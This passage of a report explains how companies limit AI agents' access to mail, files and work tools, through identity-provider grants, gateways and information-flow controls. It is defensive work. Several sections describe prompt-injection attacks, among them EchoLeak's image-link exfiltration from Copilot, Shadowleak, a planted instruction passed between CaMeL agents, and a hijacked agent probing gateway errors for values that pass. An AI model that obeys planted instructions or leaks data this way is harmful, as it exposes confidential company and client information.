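That check has to be thorough. Anthropic tells connector developers to keep a list of trusted identity providers for each customer and to reject a grant from any other issuer, even if the signature is valid. Otherwise, an attacker could set up an identity provider, sign a grant with the account manager as its subject, and receive a token for her data. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a guide to the MCP developer kit for Python, warns that the kit does not check the grant and leaves this to whoever runs the authorization server. The guide's sample server refuses grants with the wrong audience, client or resource,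 and any grant it has already accepted. A data service that omitted one of these checks would undermine the identity provider's policy, and the company's administrator would see nothing wrong in Okta.

The grant is still a draft, not a finished internet standard, and its details can change. Parecki and colleagues published the latest revision, numbered 04, on May 21, 2026. It expires on November 22, because such drafts lapse after six months unless a new revision replaces them.

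### The MCP extension and the services it covers

MCP uses the grant in an optional extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which the MCP project declared stable in June 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, a company keeps its list of approved MCP servers in the identity provider, along with access rules based on groups, roles and sign-in conditions. If the rules don't entitle an employee to a server, her agent platform never receives a token for it. Employees also no longer choose an account on a consent screen, so they are less likely to connect a private account to a work tool by mistake.

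The identity provider, the agent platform and the data service all have to support the extension. Okta warns that if an administrator configures Cross App Access for an application that doesn't support it, transactions with that application fail.

At the June launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider. The agent platforms were Claude and Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to developers, notes that Visual Studio Code offered the feature only as a preview. The first data services were Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase, and Slack was due to follow. IT Brief Australia lists more than 25 early adopters of Cross App Access, including Slack, the programming tool Cursor and the infrastructure company Cloudflare.

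None of these lists includes Google, and Microsoft appears only through Visual Studio Code. Companies therefore still approve access to the most common email and document services in other ways.

| Service | How an agent's access gets approved | On the extension's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Asana, Atlassian, Figma and others | The identity provider signs a grant | Yes |
| Gmail and Google Drive | The user consents at Google, within the administrator's limits | No |
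| Outlook and SharePoint | An Entra administrator consents for the company, then each user signs in | No |

Google's MCP servers for Workspace follow the same pattern, since Google requires a developer to set up an OAuth consent screen for them. Microsoft also has an MCP server, and Entra records the scopes each agent platform receives on that server.

The gap in mail and files matters little for a company that uses Microsoft for sign-in, mail and files. Entra handles the sign-in and issues the tokens for Microsoft 365, so its administrator can already see and cancel the connection. Parecki and colleagues forbid an identity provider from accepting its own grant within the same domain, because this could accidentally widen access. Such a company would still want the extension for its other services, such as Jira, but support for Entra lags. Atlassian's *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability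 for Enterprise Managed Authentication (XAA)*, an open request in the company's issue tracker, records that the setup instructions cover only Okta and that nobody has formally tested Entra.

The gap is wider for a company that signs in through Okta and keeps its mail at Google, because a grant that Okta signs has no effect on Gmail until Google accepts it.

Companies that don't want to depend on Okta have at least one other option under development. *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* (Tabata and Obuchi, 2026) shows how to build the extension on Keycloak, an open-source identity provider. An agent platform would still have to support Keycloak before its customers could use it to control their agents' access.

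Even if Google had fully supported the extension, the grant at Vercel would still have been possible. The extension adds a way to grant access through the identity provider but doesn't remove the consent screen. An employee who signs up for an unknown AI product can still click "Allow All" on that screen unless an administrator has restricted consent at Google.

### Claude's managed authorization

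Anthropic calls its version of the extension Enterprise-managed auth. It works on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans and became generally available on August 24, 2026, according to Proser's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA*.

To set up this access, an administrator configures the connection in Okta, turns on managed authorization in the data service's settings, and then chooses in Claude which roles get the connector. The administrator can test the connection in Claude before turning it on. A company could start with one custom role, such as a role for the sales team, and add others later.

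The administrator also chooses which scopes Claude may request, first for all selected roles and then more narrowly for individual ones. For example, sales staff might be allowed only to read the project tracker, while project managers can also edit it. Unlike blocking a tool in Claude, this keeps the unwanted scope out of the token.

A mistake in Claude's settings could still make the request too broad, so a careful company would also set an upper limit in the identity provider. Okta issues a grant only for scopes that the administrator has allowed on the connection between the two applications, even if the agent platform requests more.

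Claude's fallback sign-in can allow access that the identity provider has not approved. When a company allows both managed authorization and individual sign-in for a connector, Claude tries managed authorization first and asks the user to sign in herself if it fails. Anthropic intends this to keep people working while a problem with the identity provider is fixed. Its description doesn't distinguish an outage from a refusal, so an administrator should test what happens when Okta refuses a user access. For sensitive data, it is safer to require the connector to use only the identity provider, which Claude also supports. Staff would then lose the connector during an Okta outage once their tokens expired.

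The second is that staff can still add personal connectors. An employee could connect a note-taking service unknown to the company, and her agent could then read from the approved project tracker and write to the unapproved service in the same task. Okta's policy would cover only the tracker.

Anthropic states in its help article that the identity provider's policies and the connected service's permissions, not Anthropic, govern access decisions, scopes and the data a connector can reach. This is right about who signs the grants and issues the tokens. But an administrator makes several of the decisions in Claude's settings, including which roles get a connector and whether the fallback is on, and Anthropic's software has to carry them out. The platform's settings therefore also affect access, and the statement is better read as a description of who has final authority over the data.

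Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* promotes the feature mainly for its convenience, since connectors are ready the first time someone opens Claude. WorkOS quotes an IT engineer at the finance company Ramp, who describes 2,000 employees connected through Okta with "zero extra steps". In its announcement, the MCP project complains that individual authorization keeps most of the available tools switched off.

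The inconvenience of consent screens also gave some crude protection, because people seldom bothered to connect a service they had no use for. If a company connects every tool that a role might need, each employee's agent starts with tools that the employee may never use. Each extra tool gives an attacker another place to plant instructions and another way to have them carried out. A company that removes the screens can recover some of the protection by defining smaller groups in the identity provider, for example by giving the design tool only to designers.

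### When someone leaves or changes jobs

Revoking access through the identity provider stops new grants at once, but the data service may continue to accept an access token it has already issued. Anthropic's help article states that existing sessions end when the access token expires or someone revokes it. This is more exact than MCP's documentation, which describes revocation through the identity provider as taking effect "immediately".

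The delay depends on two lifetimes. In the worst case, the identity provider signs a grant just before an administrator removes the employee, and the platform exchanges it just before it expires. If g is the lifetime of the grant and a the lifetime of the access token, access can last for up to

```
g + a
```

after the removal. In the example with John Connor, that is one minute plus 24 hours. The sample code in MCP's Python guide gives both the grant and the token five minutes, which makes ten minutes in all. These are illustrative values from documentation, and a real company would have to find out what its own services use. In 24 hours, an agent that is already running could copy a great many files.

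Anthropic points out that companies can shorten token lifetimes without inconveniencing users, because the platform gets a new grant in the background when a token expires. Anthropic doesn't control either lifetime. The identity provider sets how long the grant lasts and the data service sets how long the access token lasts, so an administrator can shorten the access token's lifetime only if the data service allows it. To end someone's access immediately, she has to revoke the token at the data service or close the person's account there.

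Parecki and colleagues advise data services not to issue refresh tokens in exchange for a grant. The Python guide explains that the identity provider controls how long a person keeps access by deciding whether to issue the next grant, and a refresh token from the data service would take that control away.

However, the agent platform holds a refresh token from the identity provider. When an employee signs in to Claude through her company, Claude receives one and uses it to request new identity assertions without her involvement. Anthropic's developer documentation says that the token should be treated as long-lived for now, and that administrators will later be able to set how long it lasts. Removing an employee therefore ends Claude's access only if the identity provider also stops accepting her token, which a company can test with a dummy account.

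A change of job should take effect similarly. According to the draft, when a platform uses a refresh token to request a grant, the identity provider should look up the person's current details and apply its current policy. If the account manager moves from sales to finance, her next grant should reflect her new group. A token issued before the move may still carry her old scopes until it expires.

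None of this affects tokens issued without going through the identity provider. If she connected Asana through its own consent screen a year ago, Asana may still honour that consent after Okta has closed her account. A company that adopts managed authorization should therefore look for old individual grants at each data service and cancel them.

### What a grant leaves open

A grant determines which person may reach which service, through which agent platform and with which scopes. It usually can't control which document the agent opens or who receives a message. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* describes the same limit in the MCP extension, which doesn't inspect an agent's requests once the data service has issued a token.

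Suppose the account manager's agent gets a Slack token in the morning with permission to read and post messages. In the afternoon it reads a message with a hidden instruction to post a client's contract terms in a channel that includes outsiders. If the agent obeys, Slack publishes the post because the token is valid and has the right scope. Okta does not check the post, since it approved posting in general that morning.

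The grant also doesn't distinguish between two agents that belong to the same person. Its client field identifies the platform, such as Claude, not the agent running on it. The draft allows for a separate "actor" field that could identify the agent, but Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for it to later work. They warn that without those rules, a platform might combine a valid user's token with an unrelated actor's token and obtain a grant that overstates what the actor may do.

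Removing the consent screen also means an agent can gain scopes without the user's approval. In ordinary OAuth, a platform that needs broader access may have to send the user back to approve it. With MCP's Python kit, when a data service refuses a call for lack of a scope, the platform automatically requests a new grant that adds the missing scope. The identity provider can approve the request without involving anyone if its policy allows that scope. It may require a fresh sign-in if the existing one was too weak, but this confirms only who the user is, not whether the task needs the extra access. An administrator should therefore assume that an agent can obtain every scope its user's role permits, even for a task that needs only one.

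A partial remedy already exists in the draft. Instead of a plain list of scopes, a platform can request structured authorization details, which describe each permission in separate fields. The draft's example permits the action "read" at the address of a chat service's channels. A mail service could in principle define something narrower, along these lines:

```
type        send_email
actions     send
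recipients  alice@client.example
```

The recipients field is a hypothetical example. If a mail service supported it, the identity provider could check the address against the company's client list before signing the grant, and the mail service could refuse to deliver to anyone else. Together, these checks would prevent the problem in Zhou and Zhang's example, where a token for sending one summary to Alice also let the agent send it to Bob.

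This would require the data service to define the fields and enforce them on every request, and the identity provider to hold policies that refer to them. The MCP extension's guide describes grants in terms of scopes and resources, and an administrator setting up Claude chooses scopes, so neither offers a recipient rule of this kind.

Structured details also work better when the agent knows in advance what it needs. An agent sending a summary to Alice knows the recipient, but one looking for every contract that expires in March must search before it knows which files it needs. It could request a new grant after the search, since nobody has to click anything, but the identity provider would then have to judge a series of requests using only the information the platform supplies. If the model had followed a planted instruction, the platform would request access to the wrong file in the same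 format as the right one. The identity provider could refuse only if a rule written beforehand, such as a list of client folders, excluded that file.

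## Limits enforced by a third-party gateway

An identity provider is no longer involved once it signs a grant, but a gateway handles every call the agent makes afterwards. In the Slack example, a gateway between the agent and Slack could block the one post that the planted instruction caused, because that post was going to a channel that includes outsiders, and still allow the agent's other posts.

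O'Leary (2026), in *Two questions every security review asks us*, follows a single call through the gateway that the software company Composio sells. If the account manager's agent made the call, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The agent platform sends the gateway a tool call, such as `send_email`, with a key that identifies the session.
2. The gateway matches the session to a company, a project and a user, and looks up the user's role.
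3. Ordinary code checks the tool, and in some products the arguments too, against the rules for that role.
4. If the call passes, the gateway decrypts the user's access token, adds it to the request and sends the request to the mail service.
5. The gateway returns the reply to the agent platform and records the call.

If the call fails the check, the agent gets an error. The gateway leaves the token encrypted and logs the attempt, as Choubey explains in *Access control for AI agents* (2026), another Composio article.

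The model never receives the token, so planted text can't make it reveal one. The session determines whose token the gateway uses, so the model can't choose that. A hijacked model can still misuse every tool the session permits.

By default, Composio's logs keep the full text of requests and replies for up to a year. When agents read mail through the gateway, the logs keep copies of that mail, and the sharing settings at Google or Microsoft don't apply to those copies. A customer can turn off full-text logging, but that doesn't delete what the logs already contain.

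### Hiding a tool or refusing a call

An agent platform normally starts by requesting a connector's list of tools. A gateway can leave forbidden tools off the list, as Uppala's proxy did, or list them and block calls to them.

Hiding a tool is suitable when a role never needs it, and the shorter list gives the model less to read. The gateway must still refuse any call to a hidden tool. *Per-Role Tool Catalogs for Your MCP Server* (martyn, 2026) describes how Zuplo's gateway returns a "not found" error for such a call. If a user's group has no access to any tool in a set, the gateway rejects the connection before the set loads.

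Hiding a tool from an agent blocks every call to it, whatever the arguments. The account manager's agent needs `send_email` on its list of tools to write to any client, so only a check on each call can stop it from emailing a stranger. Redpanda's gateway refuses calls whose arguments fall outside set limits and returns an error that names the invalid argument. An agent that made a mistake can then correct it, but a hijacked agent could use the same error to look for a value that passes.

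A refused call also gives the security team evidence that something prompted the agent to attempt it. If an email tells an agent to delete files but the agent has no tool for that, it will probably never try, and nothing unusual will appear in the log.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

The Agent Access Model, which Silverlock published on Cloudflare's blog in August 2026, is a stricter and more detailed design. Cloudflare sells the kind of network and computing infrastructure the design needs, so it would gain if companies adopted it. Google's Beyond Zero is meant to make each access decision smarter, whereas Silverlock would give the agent less access to begin with, so there is less to decide.

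When a task starts, the system calculates a ceiling for it:

```
C = T ∩ U ∩ A ∩ R
```

T is what the template for this kind of task allows, U is what the user may do, A is what the agent service may do, and R is what the data's owner and the company's general policy allow. Someone writes the template once, so a company that runs the same job a thousand times maintains only one policy. The agent can't exceed C during the task, and wider access requires a new task with its own authorisation.

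The system then issues a credential for that task alone. The credential identifies the agent, the person and the task, and it expires no later than the task ends. It works only with a secret key held by the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, so a thief who copied only the credential couldn't use it. The proof made with that key covers a request's address but not its contents, so the harness has to finalize the whole request, including the recipient, before checking it, and send exactly what it checked.

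Silverlock checks each tool call in the harness and uses a network control to check where the agent's traffic goes. The network control is necessary because an agent that can run a script that opens its own internet connection can get around even a perfect rule about tools. It can't replace the harness check because it can usually identify the destination of encrypted traffic but not the recipient of an email. Ideally, a bug in one check would leave the other working, but both depend on the same policy system and have to refuse requests if it fails.

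For the account manager's weekly summary, a template could allow a mail search only if the senders are on the client list and the dates are within the past seven days. Until now, that limit existed only in the filters the model wrote. The check would also have to cover the tool that opens a message by its ID, because the ID doesn't show who sent it. The harness could accept only IDs that a permitted search had returned.

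Templates tend to be too broad or too narrow at first, so Silverlock adds a review of how agents use them. If a permission goes unused over many successful runs, the system proposes removing it. If agents keep failing because of the same refusal, it may propose adding a permission. A person decides, because an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Approved changes apply only to future tasks. (A separate mechanism, the Trust Ratchet, removes permissions during a task before protected data reaches the agent.)

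Silverlock reports no measurements. A company can build its full design only around agents the company runs itself. In ChatGPT and Claude, the vendor owns the harness, and requests to Gmail come from the vendor's servers instead of the company's network. For these hosted agents, a company can replace the platform's own connector with a gateway, which checks tool calls but not network traffic.

The design also does not solve the problem of the finance officer's agent in a shared channel. Silverlock is "not comfortable" claiming that anyone can build a complete solution today, and points out that caching can cause the same leak. If a system saves an answer produced with Alice's rights and reuses it for Bob, Bob may receive data he has no right to see.

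### A commercial gateway and an open-source one

MintMCP sells a gateway that bases permissions on the groups in a company's identity provider. An administrator assembles a bundle of connectors and tools, which MintMCP calls a Virtual MCP, and assigns it to a group. MintMCP's *Role-based access control* gives this example:

| Group | Services in its bundle | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Customer records, messaging, calendar | Each user's own |
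| Engineering | Source code, issue tracker, system monitoring | Each user's own, plus a shared read-only credential for a knowledge base |
| Support | Customer records (read-only), support tickets, knowledge base | Shared accounts, with the user's identity passed on |

If someone moves from sales to engineering, her agent gets the engineering bundle after the gateway next copies the directory. The same connector can also appear in several bundles. For example, all employees could get a Salesforce bundle with only the reading tools, while a small sales operations group gets a second bundle that includes the writing tools.

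Roles in MintMCP combine much as they do in ChatGPT and Claude. Someone in two groups can use both groups' bundles, so her agent could again combine the finance team's files with the sales team's email. MintMCP's organisation-wide administrators also bypass every bundle's access policy. In Workato's competing *MCP Gateway*, administrators have no access until they add themselves to a group, and they can restrict individual tools to particular groups.

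The credentials column matters as much as the tools. When users share credentials, MintMCP's rules and choice of tools may be the only limits on each user, unless the service also checks the identity that the gateway passes on. martyn warns that if the gateway's own rules check the agent's identity instead of the user's, everyone who uses the agent gets the combined access of all its users.

Agentgateway is an open-source gateway, hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, that a company can run on its own servers. In *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, Posta, Pathan and Kobler explain how it lets older agents use the signed grants described in the previous section. The agent signs its user in as usual, and the gateway obtains the grant and the access token on the agent's behalf. The company configures this, including the scopes, once in the gateway instead of rewriting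 every agent. Pathan works for Okta, which benefits when more agents can use such grants.

### The case for an outside vendor

A gateway can apply one policy to several agent platforms. MintMCP places its gateway between a company's data and models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company could write one rule that bars the sales group's agents from personnel files, instead of configuring each platform separately, and keep that rule when it changed platforms. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an exception because it reads Microsoft 365 mail and files inside Microsoft's own service, where an outside gateway can't intercept the request.

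An outside vendor's code is also separate from the agent platform's, so a mistake like the Copilot labelling fault is unlikely to disable the platform's limits and the gateway's at once. The vendor doesn't sell the agent, so it has less reason to loosen limits that make the agent less useful. It still has some reason to, though. Composio, for example, measures its free plan in tool calls, so it presumably earns more when agents do more.

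The strongest argument for a gateway is that its rules can be finer than scopes. The documentation for LiteLLM, another gateway, includes a rule that lets a model send mail only if every "to" and "cc" address belongs to one domain. Neither the administrator settings for connectors in ChatGPT and Claude nor Gmail's scopes can express this. Such rules need careful writing, though. The example doesn't check blind copies, so if the mail tool accepts a "bcc" field, an injected instruction could use it to send the message outside the company. Choubey also cautions that Composio's controls are coarser for some of its less popular connectors.

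A gateway also records what agents do after they connect. An identity provider's log covers which agent platforms request access to which servers, for whom and with what scopes, according to *How MCP's enterprise authorization extension changes AI agent access control* (Ngiam, 2026). Records of individual tool calls have to come from the gateway or the MCP server. Ngiam writes for MintMCP, which sells such records, but this division of logging follows from how the grants work.

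### Bypass, stale rules and delay

A gateway can check only the requests that pass through it. O'Leary explains that Composio withholds access tokens from its customers' developers partly because calls made directly with a token would bypass its rules and logs. An employee can still bypass the gateway by connecting Claude directly to Gmail, or by clicking "Allow" for a product the company doesn't know about.

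Only the data service can close those routes. In Google Workspace, an administrator could trust the gateway's application and block the rest. Google would then apply the same setting to every agent platform behind the gateway, so the company would rely on the gateway to distinguish ChatGPT from Claude.

Rules also go out of date when a service changes its tools. MintMCP and TrueFoundry let administrators choose whether new tools start on or off, and Zuplo's tool selection hides new tools until someone selects them. A gateway can still let a new tool through even if it refuses unknown tools by default. An example in LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* does this by allowing every tool whose name begins with `mcp__github_`. If GitHub's connector gained a tool for deleting repositories, the rule would already permit it. Stacklok's gateway warns administrators when a server's tools no longer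 match the definition on record, but comparing names won't catch a tool whose behavior changes while its name stays the same.

Limits set elsewhere don't always carry over to the gateway. Zuplo's gateway issues its own token with one fixed scope, so the scopes an administrator chose in the identity provider never reach the gateway's rules. martyn advises basing the rules on groups instead of scopes. A company that had limited its sales staff to reading would have to enter that limit again in the gateway.

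Delay is usually a smaller problem. Uppala's proxy added little, but it ran on the same machine and didn't scan any text. Enkrypt, a vendor comparing its own gateway with its rivals', reports that its text scan takes about 29 milliseconds and that some alternatives take 100 to 500. Over 200 calls, scanning would therefore add between about 6 and 100 seconds. MintMCP's *Gateway middleware* recommends simple rules where they suffice, because custom code that rewrites requests or results is heavier.

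An outage does more harm than a delay, because every agent behind the gateway loses access at once. After a May 2026 break-in, Composio deleted all its customers' existing API keys, the credentials their software used to reach the gateway. Any customer who hadn't already created a new key lost service.

### One company holding many customers' tokens

A gateway that adds credentials to requests has to store or be able to obtain them. An attacker who breaks into it may therefore reach the data of many companies without fooling a model or an employee at any of them.

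The theft of tokens from Salesloft in August 2025 is the best-known example. Salesloft sells sales software and owns Drift, an AI chat agent that companies connect to their customer records in Salesforce. Drift stored its customers' tokens as a gateway does, though it was not one. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that customers probably thought of Drift as just an approved Salesforce app, but that the safety of their Salesforce data depended on Salesloft's cloud account.

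According to Salesloft's account of the investigation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems, then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for Drift customers' connections. SpecterOps traces the move into the cloud environment to Salesloft's practice of keeping cloud credentials in GitHub.

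*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of what followed. From August 8 to at least August 18, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The attacker first counted the records, then copied customer accounts, support cases and user details, and searched them for passwords and cloud keys that would open further systems. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens.

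On August 9, the attacker also used tokens from a feature called Drift Email to read mail in what Google called "a very small number" of Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this only on August 28 and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft had earlier indicated that customers who didn't use Salesforce were unaffected. The tokens opened only the mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift, so the data service's limit still protected everyone else in those companies.

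Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers". By September, The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. The figure of 700 is best read as the number exposed, since Google didn't say the attacker had taken data from all of them.

Similar thefts continued in June 2026, when an attacker broke into the systems that connect Klue, a market intelligence service, to its customers' sales data. Millward's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (2026) reports that the affected customers included security companies. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the thefts involving Drift, Klue and a third vendor, Gainsight, to one criminal campaign, although in 2025 Google had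 found no compelling evidence linking the Drift attacker to other groups.

In May 2026, an attacker broke into Composio, a company that sells an agent gateway. According to its incident report (Composio, 2026), the attacker entered through an internal AI tool for monitoring the company's systems and eventually ran code where the gateway executes tool calls. The report lists 5,001 leaked connections to GitHub, 12 to Gmail and a handful to other services. These were about 0.3% of active connections, which implies that Composio held roughly 1.7 million.

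According to that report, the attacker used Gmail tokens stolen from Composio's staff to get into other systems that let people sign in through an emailed link. Permission to read mail can therefore be enough to open other accounts. Composio also found that it couldn't revoke some tokens, including those for applications that a Workspace administrator has approved for their company, because Google refuses such requests. The administrator has to remove the application in Google's console, and so needs to know about the gateway's breach.

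News of a gateway breach may have to pass through several companies. In *Composio Security Incident* (2026), Hyperagent told its customers that the break-in at Composio had affected some of their GitHub tokens, although Hyperagent's own systems were untouched. Hyperagent used Composio to connect to outside services, so a customer who had checked only Hyperagent's security would have missed the company that held the tokens.

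Agent platforms hold tokens too, so avoiding gateways doesn't remove the risk. If a company connects three platforms to its mail, three vendors hold tokens for the same mailboxes, and a gateway could reduce that to one. Data services can also leak credentials through their own connectors. Marc David's *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (2026) recounts how an attacker exploited a flaw in the MCP server of Mittwald, a German web host, read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects.

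A company can keep the tokens itself by running an open-source gateway such as agentgateway, but then its own staff have to secure and update it. Composio now offers an intermediate option. The customer holds the encryption keys, and only a small proxy in the customer's cloud handles unencrypted tokens. Someone who broke into Composio could no longer decrypt stored tokens, and the customer could disable all of them by revoking one master key. But Composio would still run the system that determines which calls to make, so an intruder there might be able to send unauthorised requests through the proxy without seeing a token.

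## Restricting where data may go after the agent has read it

The account manager's agent may be allowed to open a confidential file of profit margins and to write to clients, but it must not send the margins to a client. A gateway that checks only who receives each message would allow one to Alice, because she is a client. The call `send_email(alice, text)` looks the same whether the text came from a calendar or from the margins file, and the model may have reworded the figures. To block the message, software has to track where the text came from.

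### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a flaw of this kind in 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could steal a company's data by sending an employee one email. The email looked like ordinary business mail but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the instructions, it put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

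Copilot stayed within its access rights. The employee could read the email and the documents, so Copilot could too. Removing a tool for sending email would not have stopped the attack, because Copilot had no such tool. The attack also got past a filter for planted instructions and two protections against outside links.

Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, published an advisory in June and found no sign that anyone had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and images from incoming external content.

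Such repairs close one route at a time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related flaw, Shadowleak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to Gmail. A crafted email could make the agent send inbox data to an attacker by visiting a web address that included the data. The request left from the service's own servers, so the victim's employer might not have seen it on its network. The flaw was gone by early August 2025.

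### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is a more general remedy. It attaches a label to each piece of data, gives a matching label to anything derived from that data, and checks the label before the data leaves. One useful label is the list of people who may read an item. For the account manager, it might work like this:

```
margins file                        readers {manager, finance director}
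Alice's email                       readers {manager, Alice}
reply the model drafts from both    readers {manager}
send the reply to Alice             Alice is not a reader → block or ask
```

The reply could reveal something from either source, so only people who may read both sources may read it. In general, if z derives from x and y,

```
readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
send(recipients, z) is permitted if recipients ⊆ readers(z)
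```

The check is useful even without an attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. The inbox contains a preview of the sales figures from Priya and a message from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. An agent trying to be helpful might include them in its reply to Marco. The reader lists prevent this, but would allow it if Priya had copied Marco into her email.

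If the agent has read the margins file, its reply gets the label {manager} whatever the content, even if it is only "See you on Tuesday", because software can't reliably tell which inputs influenced a model's output.

Another label records integrity, meaning whether the data is trusted or might come from an attacker. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine the two labels in two rules:

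- The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the call.
- The agent may send data only to people who may read it.

The rule about readers limits what a hijacked agent can give away, though it does not prevent prompt injection by itself. A company can require the agent to meet both rules or let it meet either one. Suppose the account manager asks the agent to send a summary of Alice's emails to her boss, who is not on the emails' reader list. If one rule is enough, the agent may send the summary as long as the decision to send it came only from the account manager's request. This is convenient, but it also lets an employee send a confidential file to anyone by asking the agent. To prevent that, the company has to require both rules.

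Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, but EchoLeak leaked data through an answer. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, so that the check on tool calls covers them too.

### CaMeL

Once a model has read a stranger's email, everything it decides afterwards is potentially untrusted. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by splitting the work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. For the summary to the boss, the program might be:

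```
emails  = search_email(sender="alice@client.example", days=7)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(to="boss@company.example", body=summary)
```

The planning model writes all three lines before the program fetches any mail. A hidden instruction in an email could distort the summary, but it can't add a fourth line that sends the mail to someone else. The software that runs the program records that `summary` came from `emails`, and can apply the rule about readers when it reaches `send_email`.

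The planner has to set out every step in advance, so it can't handle a request like "do whatever Alice's email asks", where the right steps depend on text it never sees. It also needs a description of the format of each tool's results, which someone has to write for every tool. If the program contains an "if", untrusted text can influence which branch runs, although it can't add a new one.

In its first tests, on AgentDojo, CaMeL gave much better protection than filtering tools or marking untrusted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that early designs of this type reduced task completion by up to 30%. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published results for newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across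 five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planners therefore reduce this loss but don't eliminate it. The AssetOpsBench tests used no rules about where data could go, so a company that added reader lists would probably see a larger drop in completed tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found the protection can fail when agents work together. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send Julie a summary on Slack. All three used CaMeL. The database contained a planted instruction, which the coordinator received as data and copied into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

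Their repair, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the record of where each value came from. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it independently, and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the repair lowered task completion by another 3.2 points.

The newest models may still need these restrictions. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that test with no defence at all, but the benchmark's attacks are fairly weak. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a much larger exercise, with 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models. Every model obeyed some of the attacks, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

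### Fides and its successor

Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model react to what it finds. Fides puts untrusted data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it or have a quarantined model process it. The planning model can also open the variable, but its later actions then count as untrusted.

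The quarantined model can be limited to a fixed form of answer. For example, the planner can check whether any of three emails contains a meeting request and receive only "yes" or "no". That answer cannot contain a planted instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. But even a one-word answer can have serious consequences. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the agent checks with a source whether a draft has approval for external release. A "yes" could lead the agent to send confidential data out of the company, so the answer should count only if it comes from someone with authority to approve the release.

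In the original tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded once the agent had to follow the rules, with or without Fides's variables. The variables mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under the rules. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | Fides with rules |
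|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because the rules allowed many travel tools even after the agent had read untrusted data. Hiding that data in variables helped little there, and GPT-4o used the variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

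The figure of zero attacks depends on labeling the right fields as untrusted. Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

Kolluri and colleagues built a successor, Prudentia, which gives the planning model information about the labels and rules so that it can avoid breaking the rules. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as Fides but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

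### The Trust Ratchet

CaMeL and Fides need an agent built to track individual values. The Trust Ratchet, part of Cloudflare's Agent Access Model, needs to know only that the agent has asked for protected data. Silverlock has the company declare in advance which data is protected and which permissions an agent loses by reading it. When an agent requests such data, the following happens:

1. The harness receives the data but withholds it from the model.
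2. The harness and the network controls remove the outbound permissions listed in the policy, stop work already under way and close the affected connections.
3. Every enforcement point confirms that it has adopted the new limits. If any confirmation is missing, the data stays withheld.
4. The harness releases the data to the model.

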